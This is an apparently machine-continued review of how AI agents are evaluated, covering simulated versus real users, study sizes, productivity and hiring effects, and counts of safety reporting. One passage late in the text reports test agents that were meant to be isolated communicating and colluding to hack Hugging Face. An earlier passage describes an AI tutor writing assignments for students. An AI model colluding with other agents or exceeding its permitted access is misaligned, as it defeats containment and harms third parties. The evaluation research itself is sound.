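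Records from programming teams show why counts of finished work are not enough. *Vibe Coding* describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, gains in individual output had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per contribution had grown several times faster than output. An agent's task score would reflect only the extra output. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the data cannot show how much of these other increases AI caused, and effects on whole firms are even harder to trace. The review also notes that Anthropic's staff reported large gains in their own work and merged more contributions per day. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt such self-reports, and the number of contributions measures volume more than value.

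Records can also show an assistant failing at its job while giving accurate answers. *Interaction Readiness* (Venkatesh, 2026) examined StudyChat, a public collection of conversations between university students and an AI tutor in autumn 2024. The tutor apparently ran on GPT-4o-mini, with no instruction except to be a helpful assistant. One student had to write a personal response to a documentary about automation. The student sent the tutor a few notes, and it turned them into a polished text ready to hand in. The tutor's response would probably have passed a test of accuracy or safety.

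Venkatesh scored 50 of the 937 conversations on whether the tutor understood what the student wanted, kept within a tutor's authority, used a suitable tone, and recovered from misunderstandings. The tutor failed on authority more often than it passed, usually by doing work that the student should have done. Five trained raters agreed on about 75% of scores in a subset, which is reasonable for a new scheme but leaves a lot of room for judgement. Venkatesh did not measure how much the students learned. StudyChat found that students who used the tutor to write reports or get around an assignment's aims tended to do worse in exams, though this may be partly because weaker students relied on it more.

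There is less direct evidence on how well people supervise agents. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to measuring the share of errors that people miss. Participants left the planted defect in place in 43 of 71 tasks (about 61%). That share is too large to leave out of a prediction, and a test without people cannot measure it. The researchers chose these defects because the required checks did not catch them, so the figure would be too high for an agent's mistakes in general.

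### Language models in place of people

A developer could try to get this knowledge more cheaply from simulated users, which Weidinger and colleagues considered too immature in 2023. Ibrahim and colleagues are more open to them and count a test as interactive if its simulated users adapt realistically to what the system does. Developers have since come to depend on such users. In the banking test, Shi and colleagues script some of the simulated customers' behaviour. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The script gives every agent the same surprise, but it still relies on the designers' guess about what customers do.

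Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, stayed the same. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. Testing with only the easiest models would have missed about two-fifths of the failures that occurred with people (14.2 of 36.4 percentage points).

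The customers simulated by GPT-4o were too easy to deal with. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was three times as likely to be polite. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed a name and a postcode, ran into an authentication error, and could not say which order it was. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three messages, while the person took eight.

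Giving information in pieces makes the agent's work harder. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 15 leading language models did about 39% worse on average when researchers spread the same instructions over several messages. This effect may also explain part of the result in Bean's medical study.

Some simulators did better on success rate, the figure that matters most to developers. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. The rates differed by about 8 points on average between batches of people, and by about 10 between GPT-4o and people, although GPT-4o's style was among the least human. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, but its success rates were off by 17 points. So testers can't choose a simulator by how natural it sounds.

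*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the shop tasks from 67% to 76%, a difference as large as a developer might hope to get from improving the agent.

The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent had passed these tasks 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time with a simulated customer, so its average in simulation was 50%. With American participants it was 45%. The averages were close, but success rates at some difficulty levels differed much more. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks it had passed 60% of the time.

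Part of the first difference is probably due to chance. Each level is based on five runs, and an agent that passes a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks only by bad luck. Chance does not explain the second difference as easily. The agent passed about 68% of all the shop tasks in simulation, so the 60% group should have scored slightly higher in a rerun, if anything.

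The agent also succeeded less often with some groups of people. It succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, though the 33% comes from only 22 participants. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Testing with a single simulated customer produces one success rate for everybody, so a company that relied on it would not learn that its agent serves some groups much worse than others.

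### Can better simulators close the gap?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator based on GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and get frustrated. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start. But it expressed too much uncertainty, its overall resemblance to people fell from 71 to 65 on their 100-point index, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. This was a small test of one prompt, so a different prompt might work better.

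Training simulators on real conversations looks more promising, based on *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents. It cites work by Naous and colleagues in which these simulators lowered an assistant's apparent performance and exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specially trained to simulate users or imitate people, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. Only a comparison with real people can show whether an agent fails because the simulated user is realistic or because it plays its role poorly.

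Tests with simulated users are even less able to settle questions about harm. ImpactBench covers 809 measures of how AI might affect people, from learning to mental health. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations, which another model then judged. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which suggests that it judges transcripts fairly well. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark could not measure whether anyone learned less or became lonelier. It measures behaviour that experts expect to affect people, and the researchers say that such measures should ultimately be tied to validated human outcomes.

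People's judgements of whether an agent succeeded can also be unreliable. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Some of this disagreement arises because the grader accepts only one outcome and the version of τ-bench they used contained known errors. But a customer also cannot see the shop's records and may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid.

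These comparisons also have weaknesses. Participants were paid to act out someone else's problem, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that an AI judge accepted as good role-play, which may have removed some of the least patient customers. In both studies, people talked to a single agent, so neither can show whether simulators rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

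### How many people a study needs

Studies with people are expensive mainly because small changes in harm take a lot of observations to detect. Suppose households approve 5% of fake invoices with the current version of the bill-paying agent, and the app company wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 6%. The company gives each version to a separate group and shows each person one fake. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

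n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the company needs about 8,150 people in each group, or 16,300 in all.

The same formula applies to tests without people, so a developer would also need about 8,150 runs of each version to detect a rise in the agent's own error rate from 5% to 6%. At τ-bench's 2024 cost of 61 cents per conversation, those 16,300 runs would come to about $10,000. The same number of conversations with people, each paid $15 for half an hour, would come to about $245,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and checking their work.

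Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, and a jump in missed errors from 20% to 70%, as in the earlier example of a household that comes to trust its agent, takes about a dozen. But a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand takes about 23,500 people per group, so most experiments are too small to detect changes in the rate of rare disasters.

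Researchers can also show each person several fakes, but each extra fake adds less information than an extra person would, because careless people tend to miss many of them. If each person sees m fakes and one person's answers have correlation ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would with one fake per person. With 20 fakes each and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, so the company would need about 39,000 answers per group, from about 1,960 people. That is a quarter of the original number of people, but each of them works longer and may become suspicious after the third fake.

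### When the model changes before the trial ends

AI developers' best reply is that models change faster than trials finish. METR's first trial covered tools from February to June 2025. Its second began that August, and by the time METR published the results in February 2026, it no longer trusted the design because so many software developers refused to work without AI. A team that releases a new model every few months cannot wait for a study of the previous one. A task test gives a result on the new model the same day, and a rough measurement of the current product may be more useful than a careful measurement of one no longer sold.

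This reply is strong for a result such as "developers were 19% slower", which describes particular tools at a particular time. It is weaker for studies of how people supervise agents. Researchers can use a mock agent whose mistakes they control, and have it err in 2% of payments for one group and 0.2% for another. The results would show how people's attention changes as agents make fewer mistakes, and a developer could combine them with the error rate of a model built after the study. Researchers would have to repeat the study when agents began to make new kinds of mistakes, but not for every release.

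Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar way to save work. Once experiments with people have shown that a certain behaviour causes a certain harm, testers can check later models for the behaviour without repeating the experiments. If pressure in approval requests turned out to make people approve more fakes, a program could count the requests that use pressure. The human study would justify using this simpler test, whereas ImpactBench has to rely on experts' expectations.

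Some trials can also be faster. METR is considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose or hold back, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Assigning developers this way would stop them from selecting tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users might refuse to join. None of these changes helps with harms that take a year to appear, such as a parent's loss of skill with money. Developers' complaint that trials are slow is correct for those harms, but a task test does not measure them either.

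### What would settle the question

A study could settle much of the disagreement by giving several agents with very different scores to comparable groups of people. Researchers would choose, say, five bill-paying agents, publish their scores from the mock bank, and write down in advance what those scores predict for households. They would assign families to the agents at random and count both the wrong payments that went through and the bills paid correctly. If scores were unrelated to household outcomes, ranking the agents by score and by outcome would give the same order only once in 120 times.

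If the agents' success rates with households were ten percentage points apart, such a study would almost certainly rank neighbouring agents correctly with fewer than 400 families per agent. That is under 2,000 families in total, about 50% more than took part in Bean's medical study. Wrong payments are rarer, so the researchers would have to plant fake invoices to see enough of them.

Predicting results for the next generation of agents would be a harder test. If predictions based on the first five agents also held for agents released a year later, to within the 8 points or so by which groups of people differ from one another, developers could reasonably rely on task tests and repeat the human study from time to time. They could not rely on task tests in this way if a newer agent scored higher in the mock bank but let more fraud through in people's homes.

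Tests of the agent alone may predict some of its payments better than others. When the agent pays the water company's usual bill without asking, no person takes part, so a test with a realistic mock bank should predict the result well. When it asks a parent about an unknown gardening firm, the result depends on whether the parent reads the request.

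## Can effects at scale be measured and traced to agents?

Suppose a million households also tell their agents to keep the family's savings in whichever bank pays the most interest. One bank raises its rate by a tenth of a point, every agent notices within minutes, and by noon the agents have moved $6 billion out of a competitor, or $6,000 per household. A task test would record a million successes, even though the withdrawals may cause the competitor to fail within the week.

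Weidinger and colleagues proposed the systemic impact layer to catch effects of this kind. A developer can object that an effect spread across an economy has too many causes to attribute to one product, and that nobody can observe it before release, when the developer has to decide. Weidinger and colleagues partly concede both points. The best evidence on how well researchers can measure and trace such effects comes from software, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record nearly every step of the work.

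### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and on logs of who used AI tools and when. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

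That ratio shows that output doubled, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. Managers were pushing for more pull requests over the same months, and the company's codebase was growing. The researchers therefore used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output is 1.5 times its earlier level and the colleagues' is 1.2 times, so the estimated gain from AI is 25% (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25), not 50%.

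With this kind of comparison, the researchers' preferred estimate of the gain is 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Other versions of the method, which average the gain over all the months since each developer adopted AI, give estimates from 14% to 42%. The two most cautious versions give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output at this company, but even with complete records the estimated size of the gain depends a lot on the statistical method.

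The researchers also could not tell from the records which AI models had increased output. They looked for a jump in output after each of the three model releases during the study. As a check, they did the same for a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found a jump just as large. Developers were using AI more every month, so output would have appeared to jump after any date in that period.

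The company's chosen measure also left out the added load on reviewers. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 39% of pull requests before the target and 21% at the end. Developers did not have to undo more of their changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring. But the records don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain, and those problems can take years to appear.

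The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. In the company's older code, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant. That fits METR's earlier finding that AI slowed experts working on mature projects.

### From lines of code to software people use

Pull requests are an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from the first lines of code to finished software. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete an assigned task on their own. The table shows how much each kind of output grew among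 developers who adopted all three.

| Outcome | What it counts | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines that the developer or agent changed | 17.3 times |
| Files | Different files that contain those changes | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Bundles of related changes, saved together | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Sets of changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
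| Projects | Separate projects the developer contributed to | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the third row is the 180% rise in coding activity often cited in accounts of this research, and the 1.3 in the last row is a 30% rise in releases. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, but the 30% does not. Those agents cannot publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate an effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30% but still much larger.

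Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work at each stage. Somebody has to decide what to build, check that changes fit together, review them, test the product and publish it. Faster coding helps little if those steps take as long as before. Their model expresses this with a formula for how much output at one stage grows when output at the previous stage grows by a factor A:

growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

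Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily extra output from that earlier stage can replace human work. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files and, after four more stages, 1.09 times as many releases, compared with measured figures of 1.51 and 1.10. With these values, even unlimited code could raise output at the next stage by at most 59%, because 0.25^(−1/3) is about 1.59.

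Demirer and colleagues chose θ and σ to match these measurements, so the good fit is not an independent test of the explanation, and they describe the model as highly stylised. The model also fits the data on agents less well. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts, probably because they help with those stages directly. As agents improve, the human bottleneck may therefore shift towards the end of the process, and the gap between code and releases may narrow.

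Developers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, so their output may have risen even without it. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. To see how much of the measured gain busy periods could explain, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed a burst of extra activity that faded to nothing, while people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits. The lasting gain was about 109% for agents that work alongside the programmer, so busy periods could explain some of it but hardly all.

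The extra software does not appear to have attracted more use overall. Between 2023 and early 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store each month, and by April 2026 the monthly figure was about 100,000. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Google's app store and the store for Chrome extensions also had more new products without any rise in downloads. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Some apps may also need longer than three months to find users.

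Evidence that agents caused an outcome gets weaker as the outcome gets closer to what matters to the public. Each adopter's commits can be compared with those of a matched developer. But there is only one App Store, so Demirer and colleagues can compare its downloads only with earlier ones. Some of the new apps may exist because customers wanted AI products, not because agents made apps easier to write. A task test, by contrast, can show exactly which agent wrote the code but not whether anyone needed it.

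### Who is to blame for the missing junior jobs?

Employment is a harder case, because researchers can measure the change well and still disagree about its cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

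Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them.

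Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused, but some of their evidence points towards AI. Using data that Anthropic publishes on how people use Claude, they found that jobs for young workers declined in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it, and held steady or grew where people mostly work with it. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

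Other explanations fit the same facts. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it barely shrinks when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest that remote work may lead employers to prefer people who already know the job. Remote work spread after the pandemic in many of the same office jobs that suit AI. As The Irish Times (2026) summarises their reasoning, new workers need more supervision than experienced ones and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder when everybody is at home.

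Lambert and Schindler drew on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Like the researchers at the software company, they used difference-in-differences, but they compared occupations, regions and firms with more and less exposure to AI and remote work. When they looked at AI alone, early-career hiring fell more where exposure to AI was higher. They report that when they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

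An effect that is indistinguishable from zero is not necessarily zero. If the same occupations score high on both AI and remote work, few cases separate the two. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the uncertainty of each estimated effect would be about 1.7 times (1/√(1 − 0.8²)) what it would be if the scores were unrelated. That could hide a real effect of moderate size. Lambert and Schindler conclude that it is premature to blame AI. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* goes further and suggests that concerns about AI replacing entry-level roles may be unfounded, but the statistics do not establish this.

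Timing is a better argument for their side. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Economists writing in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, also note that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread quickly, and find that remote work contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties. A working paper by Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), finds no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

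Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own data on which occupations allow it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had grown about 19 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced this gap only to 18.5 points, but adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced it to about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Among firms with records since 2018, the gap was about 15 points after adjusting for remote work and 9 after adjusting for education.

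If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates' first jobs most, and correcting for education would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. The correction is right if young graduates are struggling for some other reason, but researchers cannot tell from the data which is true.

The two research teams also measured different things. One counted people in jobs at American firms, and the other looked mainly at the share of new hires who were early in their careers, in four countries and over a period that ended earlier. So both could be partly right if remote work started the decline and AI deepened it. The payroll sample is biased because it includes only firms that survived the whole period and overrepresents large firms. Its gap is also wider than the one in national surveys.

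Even if AI caused the whole gap, agents may not be responsible. "Exposure" describes the tasks in an occupation, not whether any employer has bought an agent. According to Demirer and colleagues, the first widely used coding agent appeared in February 2025. The gap had already reached 15% by that July, so agents are very unlikely to have caused most of it. They might have contributed to the four points added since then, but so might better chatbots, cautious employers and continued remote work. To trace any of the gap to a particular company's agent, economists would need to know which employers use it.

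### Simulating many agents before release

A developer could try to find some of these effects earlier by running many agents together in a simulation. Microsoft researchers built one called Magentic Marketplace, in which some agents act for customers and others for competing businesses. The customers' agents search for suitable businesses, exchange messages with them, compare offers and pay. Because the researchers set the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, they can calculate the best possible result and see how close the agents come.

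The leading models came close to the best result only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All of them also tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of a better offer. If households' agents hired gardeners this way, a test with a single gardener could not reveal the weakness, and a test with several might show only a small loss for one family. In a whole market, gardeners would learn that they earn more by answering quickly than by working well, and households that compare offers carefully would find fewer good ones.

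Real markets may not behave this way. The simulated customers and businesses come from the same kinds of models, so they may share habits that people lack. A real gardener builds up a reputation, offers a discount to a neighbour and stops replying to agents that waste time. Simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones even in simple conversations about returning goods, and a market contains thousands of such conversations that affect one another.

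Simulations are probably more useful for finding a weakness than for predicting its size. In the savings example, a developer could give 1,000 agents accounts at several mock banks, raise the interest rate at one bank and watch what happens. If all the money moves within minutes, the developer knows to stagger the transfers or set a limit. The simulation would not show how much money a real bank would lose, because that depends on how many households use agents, whether rival products react similarly, and how quickly the bank raises its own rate.

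Agents can also affect one another outside a market. METR reported in August 2026 that, the month before, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent, even repeatedly, cannot reveal what agents do once they find a way to communicate. Because the incident happened during an evaluation, it does not show how often customers' agents would cooperate like this, but it does show that developers cannot assume they won't.

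### Planning a release so that its effects can be traced

Companies could make attribution much easier if they kept the right records and released products in the right order. Without those records, researchers have to infer who uses an agent. Demirer and colleagues identified many users from traces that agents leave in public projects. A check against GitHub's internal records showed that, for agents that work on their own, this method had found only 24.2% of the users. The researchers could make that check, and date the adoption of several tools, only because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential data. Outside researchers will not have that data to check the results.

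For the bill-paying agent, banks would need to know which payments an agent made and whose agent it was. A short code attached to each payment would be enough. A bank could then count how much money each product had sent to fraudsters, and it could report totals by region without revealing any family's payments. These records would settle responsibility for most direct losses. If the household's agent paid the invented gardening firm, for example, the code would identify the product.

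The code is less useful for indirect effects, such as a rise in fake invoices sent to households that pay their own bills. The app company could measure that rise by releasing the agent in stages. Suppose it divides the country into 40 regions and releases the agent in 20 of them, chosen at random, in January and in the rest in July. Losses to invoice fraud then rise from $900 to $1,300 per thousand households in the early regions and from $950 to $1,150 in the others. Losses rose by $200 more in the early regions, so the agent probably added about $200 per thousand households.

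The draw has to be random because a company would otherwise start with its keenest customers, who differ from everyone else. At the software company with the doubling target, developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. If the first regions to get the bill-paying agent were also the richest, fraudsters might have been about to target them anyway.

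The number of regions limits how small an effect the company can detect. Suppose the change in losses normally has a standard deviation across regions of about $150 per thousand households. With 40 regions, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about $130. Detecting an effect of $50 with the same probability would take about 280 regions. A smaller effect could still cost the country millions, so finding "no detectable difference" would be only partly reassuring.

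Staged release also misses effects that cross regional borders, as email fraud can. If fraudsters send more fakes to the whole country once the agent appears, losses also rise in the regions still waiting for it. The comparison then subtracts the increase the regulator is trying to measure, so the $200 estimate would be too low. The company could learn a little more by offering the agent to 10% of households in some regions and 50% in others, then comparing households without an agent across the two groups. But if the fraud is national, researchers can only compare the country with its own past, as they did with the App Store.

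If two rival companies launch similar agents in the same regions in the same month, a comparison between regions measures their joint effect. A regulator could assign each company a different order of regions, but no company would have much reason to accept this on its own, because an extra six months in half the country may be worth more to it than a separate estimate of the harm it causes. Regulators would probably have to require this, and could reasonably limit the requirement to products that handle money, medicine or something else where mistakes are serious.

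The same design would be much harder to use for employment. Employers recruit across regions, and they may stop hiring juniors before they have bought any agents because they expect agents to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this problem with studies that compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, and add that the two kinds of firm differ to begin with. The effect may also take years to develop, and no government is likely to keep a useful product out of half the country for that long. The best realistic evidence on jobs may be payroll data linked to employers' records of when they introduced agents, for firms that started at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring.

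As more people use agents, the effect of agents on society grows, but the group without agents that researchers need for comparison shrinks. Demirer and colleagues had to draw their comparison developers from a year earlier, because by 2025 many programmers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. METR had trouble finding developers who would agree to work without AI. A regulator that wants to know how bill-paying agents affect fraud would have to arrange the comparison before most households have such an agent.

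## What developers have run, published and acted on

When Weidinger and colleagues proposed layered evaluation in October 2023, they also counted the existing safety evaluations of generative AI. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of these evaluations covered the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer, and 5.3% the systemic impact layer.

### How the 2023 survey counted

Weidinger and colleagues built their list from every relevant benchmark and method that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. An item counted as an evaluation if it was a set of inputs with a metric, or the application of a method such as red teaming or an experiment with users. It also needed published results from use on a generative AI system. The team then coded each item by layer, type of harm and type of output.

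These rules probably distorted the split in both directions. Surveys of public trust existed long before 2023, but the review excluded any that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, which lowered the share of the outer layers. AI researchers are also more likely to know about a new benchmark than a new paper in labour economics. But the review counted each item once, however often people used it, and developers can rerun a benchmark every week, while a user study may happen only once. Capability tests therefore probably made up an even larger share of the evaluations people ran.

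The survey had no category for actions, so it gives no figure for agents. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that capability tests dominate partly because developers' announcements mostly report such tests.

### Newer counts

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a newer count for agents. Two reviewers screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84 that proposed or applied a way to evaluate agents. Of these, 83% measured technical performance (such as task success or speed), 53% safety or governance, 30% human factors (such as trust and usability) and 30% economic returns. Only 5% followed anything over time, so very few could have detected a household that gradually stopped reading its agent's requests.

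These categories don't match the three layers. The "economic" category mostly covers the return to the company that uses the agent, while the systemic impact layer would also cover effects on the company's customers, competitors and former employees.

Only 15% of the papers measured both technical performance and human factors, and half of the papers on human factors did not report how well the agent performed. The formula for uncaught errors needs both kinds of measurement, preferably for the same product.

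Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, but in only 83% of all papers. These figures can't all be right if every paper belongs to one of the two groups, so the percentages are rough. Still, the gap between 83% and 30% is large enough that the overall imbalance is probably real.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them independent. The scores covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant the topic was left out, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results with little context, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations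 averaged 2.64.

The method probably explains part of that gap. The researchers found independent sources by searching for evaluations of each topic, so nearly every one had results to score. They included developers' reports because those accompanied a model, and scored them zero for every topic they left out. The change over time is better evidence because it compares developers with their own past, and it shows that reporting on bias and environmental impact declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release.

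Reuel and colleagues left effects on people and society out of scope because those effects depend on how a product uses the model. There appears to be no newer count of evaluations by the three layers, so it is unclear whether the 9.1% and 5.3% have risen since 2023. Ibrahim and colleagues give a partial answer, reporting that most safety evaluations still test single responses to researchers' prompts, and that tests with people or longer conversations usually assume a malicious user. A small but growing number of studies use records of real conversations.

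### Thirty agents and four cards

The 2025 AI Agent Index comes closest to a census of deployed agents. Staufer and colleagues collected public information about 30 products up to 31 December 2025, under 45 headings each. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and four companies made substantive comments.

Their results for evaluation were:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no public results from internal safety tests.
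- 23 had no information about testing by third parties, and Staufer and colleagues could document such testing for only three.
- Nine reported scores on capability benchmarks.
- Four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer through its screen. (One passage in the same paper counts only two.)

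Platforms on which businesses build agents had the largest gaps, with about two-thirds of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Their developers mostly treat safety as compliance with data security standards. Compliance can show a household that the app company protects its bank details, but not whether the agent pays the right gardener.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 agents available in 2024 and found public results from internal safety evaluations for five of them (7.5%) and from external evaluations for six (9%). In the later 2025 edition, developers had published internal results for five of 30 agents (17%). The rise does not show that companies became more open, because the later edition dropped academic projects and concentrated on widely used products from large firms, and companies with a safety team and a press office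 would be more likely to publish in any year.

### What the three largest developers publish beyond the agent's own tests

The four agent-specific cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have also published research on users and society, but usually in separate documents about chatbots or models in general.

| Company | Agents with their own card by the end of 2025 | Capability layer | Work beyond the capability layer |
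|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, Codex | For ChatGPT Agent: policy breaches, attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements, fairness, weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Records of ChatGPT conversations, paired with surveys of users' well-being |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Information in all eight of the Index's safety fields | Data on which tasks people hand over to Claude |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | For newer Gemini models: benchmarks that include the use of tools | Research on harmful manipulation of people |

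Most of the first two columns comes from Staufer and colleagues, who read the developers' documents as of the end of 2025. The well-being research examined a chatbot. Economists have used Anthropic's data to study employment, but the data cover the use of Claude across many occupations and contain little about any one agent.

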